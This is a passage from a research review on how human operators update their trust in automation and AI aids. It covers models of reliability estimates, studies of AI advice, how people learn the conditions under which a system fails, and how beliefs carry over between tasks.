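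The models' predictions differ most for automation that rarely fails. Under Bayesian updating, a failure lowers the estimate less after a long run of successes. After 101 successes, the Bayesian in the example would estimate reliability at 98%, and one failure would lower that by about one point. Under the two-kernel rule, the same record would give a slow estimate of 0.99 and a fast estimate of almost exactly 1. One failure would lower them to 0.96 and 0.65, a gap just large enough to cross the threshold, so the reported estimate would drop by about 34 points.

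That calculation goes well beyond the data, because no participant saw 100 successes in a row. If it holds, a first failure after months of faultless work would lower an operator's confidence much more than the same failure in the first week. It might not hold for experts. Strickland and colleagues suggest that people with long experience of a system may become confident enough to stop revising their estimate until something notable happens, as in the "if it ain't broke" model. Studies supporting that model have tended to give each person thousands of outcomes to learn from, compared with at most 160 in this study.

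The slow estimate can also explain why a bad spell has lasting effects, without assuming that operators hold a grudge against the aid. With a learning rate of 0.03, an outcome loses half its weight after about 23 more outcomes. If the slow estimate is 0.90 when the drop begins in the medium-drop condition, 40 vessels at 50% reliability lower it to 0.62 on average. Another 40 at 90% raise it only to 0.82, and after 80 it is still about 0.02 below its starting value.

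### Differences between people

The two-kernel rule had the best total scores, but it did not describe most participants. One model fitted clearly better than the others for 83% of participants. Among these people, either the two-kernel rule or the ordinary delta rule fitted best for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition. The "if it ain't broke" model fitted best for up to 37%. People in that group reacted little to the latest outcome but followed longer-term changes. The Bayesian model never fitted best for more than 9%.

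Strickland and colleagues found that the model with no updating best described 7–47% of participants. Some of these people may not have been trying. But the share was highest in the small-drop condition, where ignoring the evidence led to little error. Those participants had heard that the aid was 90% reliable, and it was for three-quarters of the session. A participant who always set the slider near 90% would have been wrong only during the 40 vessels when the aid's reliability was 70%.

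Operators at work may update even less often. Participants had only the vessel task to do, and the screen showed them after every answer whether the aid had been right. Someone who is also flying an aircraft may stop keeping track of the automation's record when the workload rises, and rely on what they believed before.

### Whether failures count for more than successes

Researchers often report that people lose trust faster than they build it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tested this with 75 people who tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, participants chose between two pictures, received a recommendation from an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, made a final choice, learned whether that choice was correct, and then rated their trust in the aid. Their trust changed more after the aid failed than after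 it succeeded.

A failure can lower trust more than a success raises it even if people don't give failures extra weight. An aid that is right 80% of the time succeeds four times for every failure, so for trust to stay roughly level, each failure has to remove as much trust as four successes add. The delta rule produces the same asymmetry with a single learning rate, because a failure is further from a high estimate than a success is. At an estimate of 0.90, a failure moves the estimate nine times as far as a success.

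A better test is to give successes and failures separate weights and see which comes out larger. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, did this by extending the Bayesian approach, which Wang and colleagues had applied to automation in 2018. In their model, predicted trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A success adds *w*ₛ to *a*, and a failure adds *w*_f to *b*. If the automation's true reliability is *R*, trust eventually settles at

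*R* *w*ₛ / [*R* *w*ₛ + (1 − *R*) *w*_f]

With equal weights, trust settles at the system's reliability, *R*. With *w*ₛ = 20 and *w*_f = 50, which Guo and Yang use as an illustration, trust in a system that is 90% reliable settles at 0.78.

The model was fitted to data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The threat alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, the fitted weight was larger for failures than for successes, which is better evidence of a bias than the raw size of the drops in trust. But the ratings measure trust, and someone can lose trust because a failure was annoying or harmful without believing that the system fails more often.

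The picture experiment gives a reason to distinguish trust from the reliability estimate. Yang and colleagues found that a failure lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong. The aid had made an error either way, so a reliability estimate should have fallen by the same amount. If the same holds at work, an operator who catches a failure in time may lose less trust than one who suffers its consequences, though both have seen the same evidence about the automation.

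Guo and Yang's model predicted trust better than two earlier models, with an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139. They credit part of this to the shrinking effect of each outcome as experience builds up, the same property that counted against the Bayesian model in the vessel experiments. The drones' reliability never changed during the session, so older outcomes stayed relevant. That can't fully explain the different results, because the two-kernel rule also beat the Bayesian model in the vessel condition where reliability stayed at 75%. Participants in that condition didn't know reliability was constant, and the question about the aid's next answer may have encouraged them to think about its last one. The Bayesian models also weren't quite the same, since Strickland and colleagues gave successes and failures equal weight.

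Guo and Yang also found large differences between people. Their model closely fit many participants' trust, but some people's trust swung widely from trial to trial, and four participants reported almost no trust from beginning to end.

### Changing an answer after AI advice

Operators also update a different kind of belief, about whether a particular output is correct. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an online experiment on this with 377 people in the United States. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information a person receives.) Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then gave either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise the probability. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had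 been right.

The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice. Participants changed nothing in 78.6% of them. The AI was right about 76% of the faces. Participants were right about 62% before the advice and 66% after it, so most people would have done better to follow the AI's advice more often.

Oddly, when participants did respond to the advice, they changed their estimates most if it contradicted a confident belief. Those who had put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less raised it from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% after receiving the advice "More likely Over 21". Those whose estimates were only slightly on the other side of 50% from the advice moved by about eight points, and those who already confidently agreed with it barely moved.

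Bayes' rule recommends almost the opposite. The AI gave the "over" advice for 82.5% of the faces that were over 21 and 30% of those that weren't. If its errors are unrelated to the participant's own, a belief of 2.5% should rise to

(0.825 × 0.025) / (0.825 × 0.025 + 0.300 × 0.975) = 6.6%

and a belief of 45% should rise to 69%. People who were nearly certain therefore over-reacted to contradiction, and people who were unsure under-reacted to useful advice. Kovach and colleagues also fitted a version of Bayes' rule that lets people give too much or too little weight to the advice and to their own belief. It still predicts a rise to only about 10% in the first case.

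A simpler rule fitted better. The participant treats "More likely Over 21" as a demand that the probability should be at least some value *φ*. If their belief *μ* is already that high, they leave it alone. Otherwise they compromise:

new belief = *wμ* + (1 − *w*)*φ*

The best-fitting values were *φ* = 0.68 and *w* = 0.59. With these values, the rule raises a belief from 2.5% to 29% or from 45% to 54%, and leaves a belief of 90% unchanged. The rule, called weighted subjective inertial updating, captured 95% of the predictable variation in people's beliefs, while the adjusted version of Bayes' rule captured 42%.

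The participants got no feedback, so they had little to learn from, and their answers barely changed over the 160 rounds. The results therefore don't measure how people learn an AI's reliability, but they do suggest that knowing it may not be enough to change how people revise their answers. Half the participants had received the AI's accuracy figures, including its separate success rates for people over and under 21, and they revised their answers in much the same way as everyone else.

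### Why studies find both over-reaction and under-reaction

Whether a reaction is too strong depends on whether the automation's reliability can change. Strickland and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that degrades a decision aid with a long record of success. An operator who starts from *p* = *q* = 1, has seen 500 successes and assumes that reliability is fixed would need to see 55 failures in a row before their estimate fell below 90%. Under the delta rule with a rate of 0.03, four failures would be enough. If an experiment holds reliability constant and compares people with an observer who knows this, giving recent outcomes more weight will look like a mistake. It can be useful outside the laboratory, where software and conditions change.

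The results also depend on how much evidence people get at once. In 2025, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler reported that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. The vessel experiments fit this pattern. One failure is only 2.5 times as likely at a reliability of 75% as at 90%, yet people reacted to it sharply. Ten failures in 40 outcomes are about 40 times as likely at 75%, yet people had still not fully adjusted after seeing them. Experimenters will therefore mostly notice over-reaction if they ask for an estimate after every outcome, and mostly notice lag if they ask every 40 outcomes.

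The slider's starting position can also affect the estimates participants report. In the experiments behind the "if it ain't broke" model, the slider stayed where the participant had last left it, so keeping the old estimate took less effort than changing it. Forsgren and colleagues argued in 2023 that this discouraged small adjustments, and that the delta rules fitted those data at least as well as the "if it ain't broke" model once the analysis allowed for it. In the vessel experiments, the slider returned to 50% each time, which removed this incentive to keep the old estimate but may have pulled answers towards the middle.

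A person may also learn something without reporting it. After 90 successes in 100 outcomes, one more failure should lower a Bayesian estimate by less than one percentage point, and few people would move a slider for so small a change. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes two models that separate this reluctance from slow learning. In one, people give all evidence less weight than Bayes' rule requires. In the other, they keep a correct running estimate but change their answer only when the estimate has moved far enough. The paper applies these and other models to data from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), an experiment on AI systems that handle several tasks, in which people updated more slowly than Bayes' rule implies. An operator who is only slow to revise their answer may still be ready to act when the next failure comes, while one who has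 given the evidence too little weight will be surprised again.

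## How operators learn the conditions under which automation fails

To decide which outputs to check, an operator needs to know how often the automation fails and under what conditions.

Suppose an aid identifies ships in pictures from a coastal camera. In clear weather, which accounts for 90% of the pictures, it is right 98% of the time. In fog, which accounts for the other 10%, it is right only 18% of the time. Its overall reliability is

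0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.90

Out of 1,000 pictures, the aid gets 100 wrong, 82 of them among the 100 taken in fog and 18 among the 900 taken in clear weather. An operator who has time to check 100 pictures, and knows only that the aid is 90% accurate, can only choose at random and will catch about ten errors. If the operator also knows about the fog, they can check the 100 foggy pictures and catch 82.

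### How much a known condition is worth

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures of whether a failure pattern is worth teaching to people who use language models. Coverage is the share of all errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of errors that fit the pattern divided by the number of correct outputs that fit it. The fog pattern has a coverage of 82% and an error ratio of 82/18, or about 4.6.

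Operators often know only a rough version of the true condition. Suppose that half of the foggy pictures and a third of the clear ones come from the night shift, and that darkness makes no difference to the aid. Five operators with different beliefs would get these results from 1,000 pictures:

| What the operator checks | Pictures checked | Errors caught | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pictures at random | 100 | 10 | 0.11 |
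| Foggy nights | 50 | 41 | 4.6 |
| All fog | 100 | 82 | 4.6 |
| All fog and all nights | 400 | 88 | 0.28 |
| All nights, whatever the weather | 350 | 47 | 0.16 |

An operator who distrusts the automation only on foggy nights misses half of the errors that fog causes. One who distrusts it whenever it is foggy or dark checks 300 extra pictures to find six more errors. Both still do much better than an operator who notices that many failures happen at night and blames darkness for them.

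Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if the model got at least one in three of the cases that fit it wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). They note that a lower ratio could matter in medical diagnosis, where errors do more harm.

Knowing the condition can also help an operator prevent the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people fought simulated battles alongside an AI that the researchers rigged to fail in particular situations. One version stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could use their own units to lure the enemy out of that corner so that the AI would keep fighting.

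### Working out the condition from failures

Operators often have to infer from what they have seen when the automation will fail. Suppose an inspection system judges objects on an assembly line, each of which is small or large, red or blue, and a circle or a square. The system fails on every object with a particular feature or combination of features, and on no others, and it gets a small red circle wrong.

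A first failure on a small red circle leaves seven possible explanations. The system might fail on small objects, red objects, circles, small red objects, small circles, red circles, or only small red circles. If it then fails on a small blue circle, colour can't be part of the explanation, which leaves small objects, circles and small circles. More failures on small circles won't decide between these. The operator has to notice that the system got a small square right, which rules out small objects, and got a large circle right, which rules out circles.

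An operator who remembers failures but forgets successes therefore can't work out the condition under which the automation fails, and may blame whichever condition is most common. For example, 90% of the ship-identifying aid's pictures show clear weather, so 90% of its errors would occur in clear weather even if it were equally unreliable in all weather.

If each case has *d* features, one failure leaves 2ᵈ − 1 possible explanations of this kind, or 31 for five features and 1,023 for ten. A real coding task has far more than ten features, including its language, its length, the age of the code and the wording of the request, so operators have to guess which features matter before they can start ruling out explanations.

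### What makes a condition easy to learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how three properties affect people's ability to learn an error boundary:

- **Parsimony** is how simply someone can describe the boundary. A medical aid that errs on young patients with low blood pressure has a more parsimonious boundary than one that errs on young patients with low blood pressure and also on old patients with high blood pressure.
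- **Stochasticity** is how imperfectly the description separates errors from correct answers. If the medical aid errs on every young patient with low blood pressure and on nobody else, its boundary is non-stochastic. If it gets some of those patients right, the boundary is more stochastic.
- **Dimensionality** is the number of features that describe each case. It belongs to the task, whereas the other two properties belong to the automation.

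Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game about an assembly line. For each object, an AI system called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "Compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, while pressing Compute earned nothing. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is wrong, accepting pays on average when

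4(1 − *p*) − 16*p* > 0

or when *p* is below 20%. The researchers chose at random which objects were defective, so workers could not learn to do the inspection themselves. They could score well only by learning when to doubt Marvin.

Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. That probably also removed some who had tried and failed to learn the boundary, so the results may make learning look easier than it was.

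Workers' scores moved closer to the best possible score, on average, as they played. They scored higher when Marvin erred on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it erred on two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. The three features in the example above allow 12 such combinations but 66 pairs of combinations, so workers had much more to rule out when Marvin erred on two. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose.

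However, when Marvin erred on a single combination of features, workers scored higher if that combination contained more features, even though this made it less simple. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. "Small red circles" is a longer description than "circles", but it covers fewer objects.

### One worker's mistakes

Bansal and colleagues followed one worker's choices as she used an AI system called Marvin, which was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The worker accepted a wrong answer about a small red circle and soon began to override Marvin on small red circles. But she kept accepting its answers about small blue circles, and lost money on three of them before she began to override those too. Then she made a mistake on another small red circle. She seemed to realise only then that colour was irrelevant, and she made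 no more mistakes.

After the first two kinds of failure, a perfect reasoner would have concluded that colour didn't matter. The worker seems to have learned separate facts about small red circles and small blue circles before joining them into one rule. Bansal and colleagues call a belief like her first one over-fitted, because it misses some cases that cause errors. An over-generalised belief includes too many cases, such as all small objects.

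Over-generalised beliefs may be harder to correct. Workers who trusted Marvin too much lost 16 cents each time and knew it. But they earned nothing for an override whether or not it was necessary, so they couldn't tell from their earnings when they had overridden Marvin by mistake.

### When failures follow a rule only some of the time

Few real systems fail in exactly the situations that a simple rule describes. To see what difference this makes, Bansal and colleagues varied how often Marvin was wrong about objects that fit the rule and about objects that didn't. The last two columns below give the average value of accepting Marvin's answer in each case, calculated from the game's payoffs:

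| Error rate if the rule fits | Error rate if it doesn't | Accepting if the rule fits | Accepting if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In every row, the best strategy is to press Compute if the rule fits and accept otherwise. In the first three versions, more workers chose the best action as the game went on, although the added randomness made learning harder. In the last version, the share who did so barely rose and stayed close to half.

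The method of elimination doesn't work in that last version. If the rule covers a quarter of the objects, about a third of Marvin's errors are on objects the rule doesn't cover, so the errors have no common feature for a worker to find. The worker has to compare error rates across groups of objects instead, which requires many more observations and a better memory.

Workers also had less to gain from learning. If they pressed Compute for an object that didn't fit the rule, they gave up only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the other versions. Some may have decided the safe button was good enough. So the result is weaker evidence about people's ability to learn noisy conditions than it first appears.

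Like Marvin, the ship-identifying aid fails in both conditions, but it fails only 2% of the time in clear weather. Failure is 41 times as likely in fog, whereas Marvin's errors were less than six times as likely when the rule fitted. Operators should therefore find it much easier to identify fog as the condition under which the aid tends to fail, provided they think of the weather at all.

### Whether people respond to the pattern

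*Navigating AI Errors* notes that few researchers have compared different patterns of AI errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did so with 577 adults in the United States in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, bidding separately for each one, and received 50 cents each time it produced the right diagram.

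People who had seen more errors bid less. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The kind of diagram the tool had failed on made little difference. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, and the gap was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more, because such failures are more surprising.

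Participants may have counted the errors and ignored the pattern, or they may have learned the pattern very well. If they learned it, someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams could sensibly bid less for those and more for complex ones, and these changes would largely cancel out in the average. The experiment also made the pattern easy to spot, since the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty and participants had to predict each result.

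Anthis and colleagues prefer an explanation that separates how well a tool's limits match people's expectations from how clearly people can see those limits. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people know what it can do and use it without worrying. If this explanation is right, an operator can work well with automation that fails under unexpected conditions, as long as those conditions are easy to learn.

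### How experience simplifies what operators know

Operators can learn a condition under which automation fails and later forget it. Pilots face many such conditions because of the flight management system, a computer that follows a planned route by directing the autopilot and the engines. The system's behavior depends on its mode, which sometimes changes without a command from the pilot.

Suppose the autopilot levels off at the selected altitude only if a certain mode is active, and that mode is active on 99 out of 100 descents. A pilot who forgets about the mode and believes the autopilot always levels off will be right 99 times out of 100, so day-to-day flying gives the pilot almost no reason to remember the mode. Researchers who study implicit learning (learning from experience without trying to) call this frequential simplification, because people forget the conditions that rarely make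 a difference.

People also treat cases that look alike as the same, which is called inferential simplification. If a button has the same effect in five modes, a pilot may assume it has the same effect in a sixth. A developer whose agent asks for permission before deleting files in three projects may assume it will also ask in a fourth, where someone has set it up differently.

Both simplifications are usually helpful, because nobody can remember every condition. The worker in Bansal's game, for example, needed to treat small red circles and small blue ones as the same. But people can't easily tell whether a detail is irrelevant or just hasn't mattered yet. The resulting mistakes also tend to happen in unusual situations, when the operator is busiest and has the least time to work out what is going on.

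An experiment published by Nadine Sarter and David Woods in 1994 fits this account. Experienced airline pilots flew a simulated route containing events that would reveal what they understood about the flight management system. They could make the system work in standard situations, but they had gaps in their knowledge that could cause trouble in unusual situations where time was short. The simplifications would produce gaps in the same places. But the pilots' training may never have covered those situations, and a single test can't show whether they had forgotten something or never learned it.

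Experienced operators may not know they have these gaps. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) distinguish mistaken knowledge from poor knowledge calibration, where people misjudge how much they know, and from inert knowledge, which people have but don't bring to mind when they need it. A pilot might describe the level-off condition correctly in a classroom but not think of it during a descent.

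### Limits that drivers know about but never meet

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether knowledge fades, as Beggiato and Krems (2013) did with drivers in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down to keep a set distance from the car in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over.

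Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, gives a fuller account of the experiment. The 51 participants drove the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks. All used the same system, but each first read one of three descriptions of it. One was correct, one was idealised and left out the system's problems, and one warned of extra problems that never occurred.

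With experience, the mental models of drivers who had read the idealised description, and of those who had read about extra problems, moved towards those of drivers who had read the correct description. Drivers who had read the idealised description discovered the real limits, but their trust fell from drive to drive and did not recover. Trust rose steadily among drivers who had read the correct description, even though they met the same limits. It also rose among those who had read about extra problems, from a lower starting point.

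The researchers also wanted to know whether drivers thought of the limits at the right moment. They gave drivers a visual task to do while driving, assuming that those who expected trouble would do less of it. Drivers with the correct description worked more slowly on the task when a potentially difficult situation arose. Those with the idealised description did so only after they had encountered a limit once, but then did so in similar situations on later drives. One failure apparently could teach drivers a condition as well as a written warning could, although they had to experience the failure first.

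The extra problems tended to disappear from the third group's mental models, and by the second drive these drivers were already less watchful for them. That was appropriate because the problems did not exist, but a driver could also become less watchful for a real problem that hadn't come up yet.

Whether a driver should stop believing in a limit depends on whether they have been in the situation where it would appear. Suppose a driver is 90% sure that the system loses track of the car in front on tight bends, and thinks that if it has this fault, it will fail on half of them. After five tight bends without trouble, the driver's belief should fall to

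(0.9 × 0.5⁵) / (0.9 × 0.5⁵ + 0.1) = 22%

If the driver has been only on straight roads, the belief should stay at 90%. In both cases, though, the driver has used the system for weeks without seeing it fail on a bend.

In the follow-up, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) had 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drive the same route on real roads ten times within two months. Limits that the drivers did not experience again tended to disappear from their mental models. This time the warnings came from the car's own manual, so the drivers were losing useful knowledge. A fixed route, like a commuter's, makes this more likely because it may never trigger some of the limits.

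Meanwhile, the drivers' trust and acceptance rose and then stayed high, even as they forgot some of the automation's limits. Both trust and acceptance followed the power law of learning, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement. If a driver cuts some measure of difficulty by 20% between the first drive and the second, they will cut it by another 20% by the fourth drive and another 20% by the eighth. Most of the learning therefore happens early, and these drivers had levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours in total.

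The study had only 15 drivers and no comparison group, so the reason the limits faded is unclear. The drivers may have forgotten what they had read weeks earlier, or concluded from uneventful driving that the warnings were exaggerated. Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodic reminders, which should help drivers who have forgotten. Drivers who have stopped believing the warnings probably also need to hear why they haven't seen the problem, for instance because their usual route has no tight bends.

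When adaptive cruise control fails, a driver's mental model of the system may matter more than their trust in it. In a study of 26 people, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) compared users and non-users of the system (*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*). Users' mental models influenced how they reacted to a failure, but their trust in the system did not.

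### Telling operators what the conditions are

If operators are slow to discover the conditions under which automation fails and quick to forget them, teaching them those conditions may work better. That requires someone to first find a pattern that covers enough of the errors. Stringham and colleagues looked for such patterns in 4,900 school mathematics problems, which were already sorted by the skill each one required. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, five skills had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and together they accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it accounted for 11.2% of the errors, so a person who had learned that pattern perfectly would still have had no warning of almost 89% of them. Other ways of sorting the problems might reveal better patterns, but automation that makes few errors may have no single large weakness to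 teach.

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether teaching helps. They showed 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, 20 multiple-choice questions from a range of subjects. Participants said whether they would use the AI for each question, read descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at anticipating when the AI would fail. The improvement was large, but no comparison group saw the questions twice without teaching, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the questions.

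An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues taught people the same descriptions and found no improvement in how many questions they got right with the AI's help. The two results are compatible because a person may know that the AI is likely to be wrong about a question without knowing the right answer. Knowing where to check is of limited use to an operator who lacks the skill to judge what they find.

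Participants also had to recognise which questions the descriptions applied to. It is harder to tell whether a question belongs to a type that a language model gets wrong than to notice fog. After the teaching, participants' accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have matched questions in the last two subjects to descriptions that did not clearly fit them.

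## When one failure changes beliefs about other tasks and systems

Operators often have to decide how far to trust automation with a kind of work it has never done for them, so they judge it by how well it did other work. This helps if the two kinds of work depend on linked abilities. Otherwise it misleads them, and they usually have to guess whether the abilities are linked.

Suppose a developer thinks a new AI agent is equally likely to be strong or weak at coding, and equally likely to be strong or weak at writing documentation. A strong agent gets 95% of jobs right and a weak one gets 60%, so the developer expects about 78% success at either kind of work. If the agent fails its first coding job, the chance that it is strong at coding falls from 50% to

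(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 11%

If agents that are strong at coding are always strong at documentation too, the developer should now expect 64% success at documentation. If the two strengths match in three agents out of four, the figure is 71%. If they are unrelated, it should stay at 78%. The developer can't tell which of these is right from the failure alone. They also need to know something about other agents, or about why this one failed.

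### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju measured how much people carry over their beliefs about an AI from one task to another in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 adults in the United States use one AI assistant to spot grammatical errors, plan day trips and answer questions about pictures. They scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each participant did ten items of each kind, with the three tasks in random order. On every item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then said how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

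People carried some of their belief in the AI from one task to the next. If someone's belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting belief in the next was about 3 points higher in the main analysis and about 4 points higher in a simpler analysis.

Some of this carryover probably reflects differences between people, since a person who gives high ratings in one task may give high ratings in all of them. Starting beliefs were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, the carryover shrank to 0.4 points in 10 and was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison probably understates the effect, because each person moved between tasks only twice and a high starting belief in the second task tends to raise the final belief in that task.

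The random order of the tasks gives cleaner evidence of carryover. Each extra point of actual accuracy in the previous task raised the next starting belief by 0.088 points. People who had just seen the AI get 90% right therefore started about five points higher than people who had just seen it get 30% right, which is a small effect for a 60-point difference in accuracy. Grammar was always the task the AI did badly, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of low accuracy from that of something peculiar to grammar.

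The participants were slow to correct a wrong starting belief. To find out how fast they should have corrected it, Biswas and colleagues asked them before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 70%, and would go to 73% after a success and 63% after a failure, gives their starting belief the weight of nine earlier outcomes. Bayes' rule then determines how far each real outcome should move their belief, and on average people moved about half that far.

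If that person starts the grammar task expecting the AI to be 70% accurate, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 49% after the AI gets three of ten answers right. Updates half as large would leave the estimate just under 60%, about twice the AI's true accuracy. The benchmark is uncertain, though, because many of the hypothetical answers failed basic checks, such as whether people expected more of the AI after a success than after a failure, and the strictest analysis used only 3,430 updates. Noise in the remaining answers would also make people seem slower to update than they were. Looser rules for which answers to keep gave similar results (47–49%).

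These beliefs affected whether people let the AI answer. Among participants equally confident in their own ability, a belief 10 points higher raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about a fifth. Being 10 points more confident in their own ability lowered the odds by about a seventh.

### When carrying a belief over is reasonable

Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover between unrelated tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. The participants didn't know how the researchers had set the AI's accuracy, so they could reasonably think that an assistant that was bad at grammar might be bad at other tasks too.

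How much they should carry over depends on how closely the two abilities go together across the AI systems they might be using. If the abilities vary by similar amounts and have a correlation of *ρ*, the best simple prediction is

expected ability at B = average ability at B + *ρ* × (ability at A − average ability at A)

A carryover of 3 or 4 points in 10 would therefore be about right if the correlation were 0.3 or 0.4. It would be too much for a system built from unrelated parts and too little for two tasks that rely on the same skill.

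The formula also applies only when the operator is new to a task. Once the operator has seen the automation do that task many times, that record should matter much more than its performance elsewhere. People who update slowly will rely for too long on beliefs carried over from other tasks. An operator who switches tasks often, and does each only a few times, may never stop relying on them.

### Judging machines by what people find hard

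A wrong answer to an easy question can also make people doubt performance on other tasks more than an equally wrong answer to a hard question. If a student can't add two fractions, a teacher will doubt the student's algebra as well. A mistake on a very hard problem would hardly change the teacher's opinion.

This is good reasoning about people. Suppose a strong student gets 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak student gets 80% and 20%. A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak should respond to one answer like this:

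| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Success on an easy problem | 55% |
| Success on a hard problem | 75% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 33% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 9% |

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people apply the same reasoning to AI and use human difficulty as the measure of what is hard for it. In their model, the difficulty a person imagines a task has for the AI is

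*λ* × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − *λ*) × (true difficulty for the AI)

where *λ* runs from 0, for someone who doesn't project human difficulty at all, to 1, for someone who assumes that the AI finds hard exactly what people find hard.

To test this, they needed tasks for which that assumption was false. They gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. It got 82% right and failed about as often on problems people found easy as on those they found hard. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest.

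Participants then learned whether ChatGPT had solved one problem, and reconsidered their prediction about another. A failure lowered their expectations more if the failed problem was easy for humans. The fitted difference between easy and hard failures was about five percentage points, roughly half the difference for participants who were judging another person. Problem difficulty mattered more after a success, with a solved hard problem raising expectations of ChatGPT about 13 points more than a solved easy one. Stringham and colleagues warn of the same tendency, saying that people who see a language model manage intricate work assume it won't fail at basic tasks.

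More experience did not always correct this. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, people assigned 60 problems to either an AI or a human and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". People who saw the AI beat humans on hard problems may have concluded that it was better at easy ones too.

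The same projection can turn people away from a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but some were more understandable mistakes than others. For instance, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

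### Noticing a failure and learning from it

A failure on an easy task is also easier to notice, so people may react to it more strongly without inferring anything about other tasks. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge programs that sorted sentences into descriptions of jackets or laptops. Three of the programs each sorted 22 of the 30 sentences correctly, or 73%. Participants estimated their accuracy at 66% when the mistakes were on easy sentences, 73% when they were on difficult ones, and 78% when they were on sentences that could have described either product.

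Participants in this study had to judge for themselves which answers were wrong. They caught nearly all eight mistakes on the easy sentences but accepted more than half of the mistakes on the ambiguous ones. Their estimates of accuracy followed the number of answers they had disagreed with, so this result, which researchers often cite as evidence that people punish easy mistakes more, may only show that participants counted the mistakes they noticed. Dreyfuss and Raux ruled out this explanation in their own experiment by telling participants whether each answer was right.

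The type of mistake an AI makes can affect how people rate it, but whether it makes mistakes at all can matter more. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that an AI received an average rating of 56 when the people it missed were easy to see, compared with 73 and 70 when they were harder to see. But an AI with plausible misses scored 29 points below a perfect one, and an AI with implausible misses scored only another 12 points lower.

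### When easy failures make no clear difference

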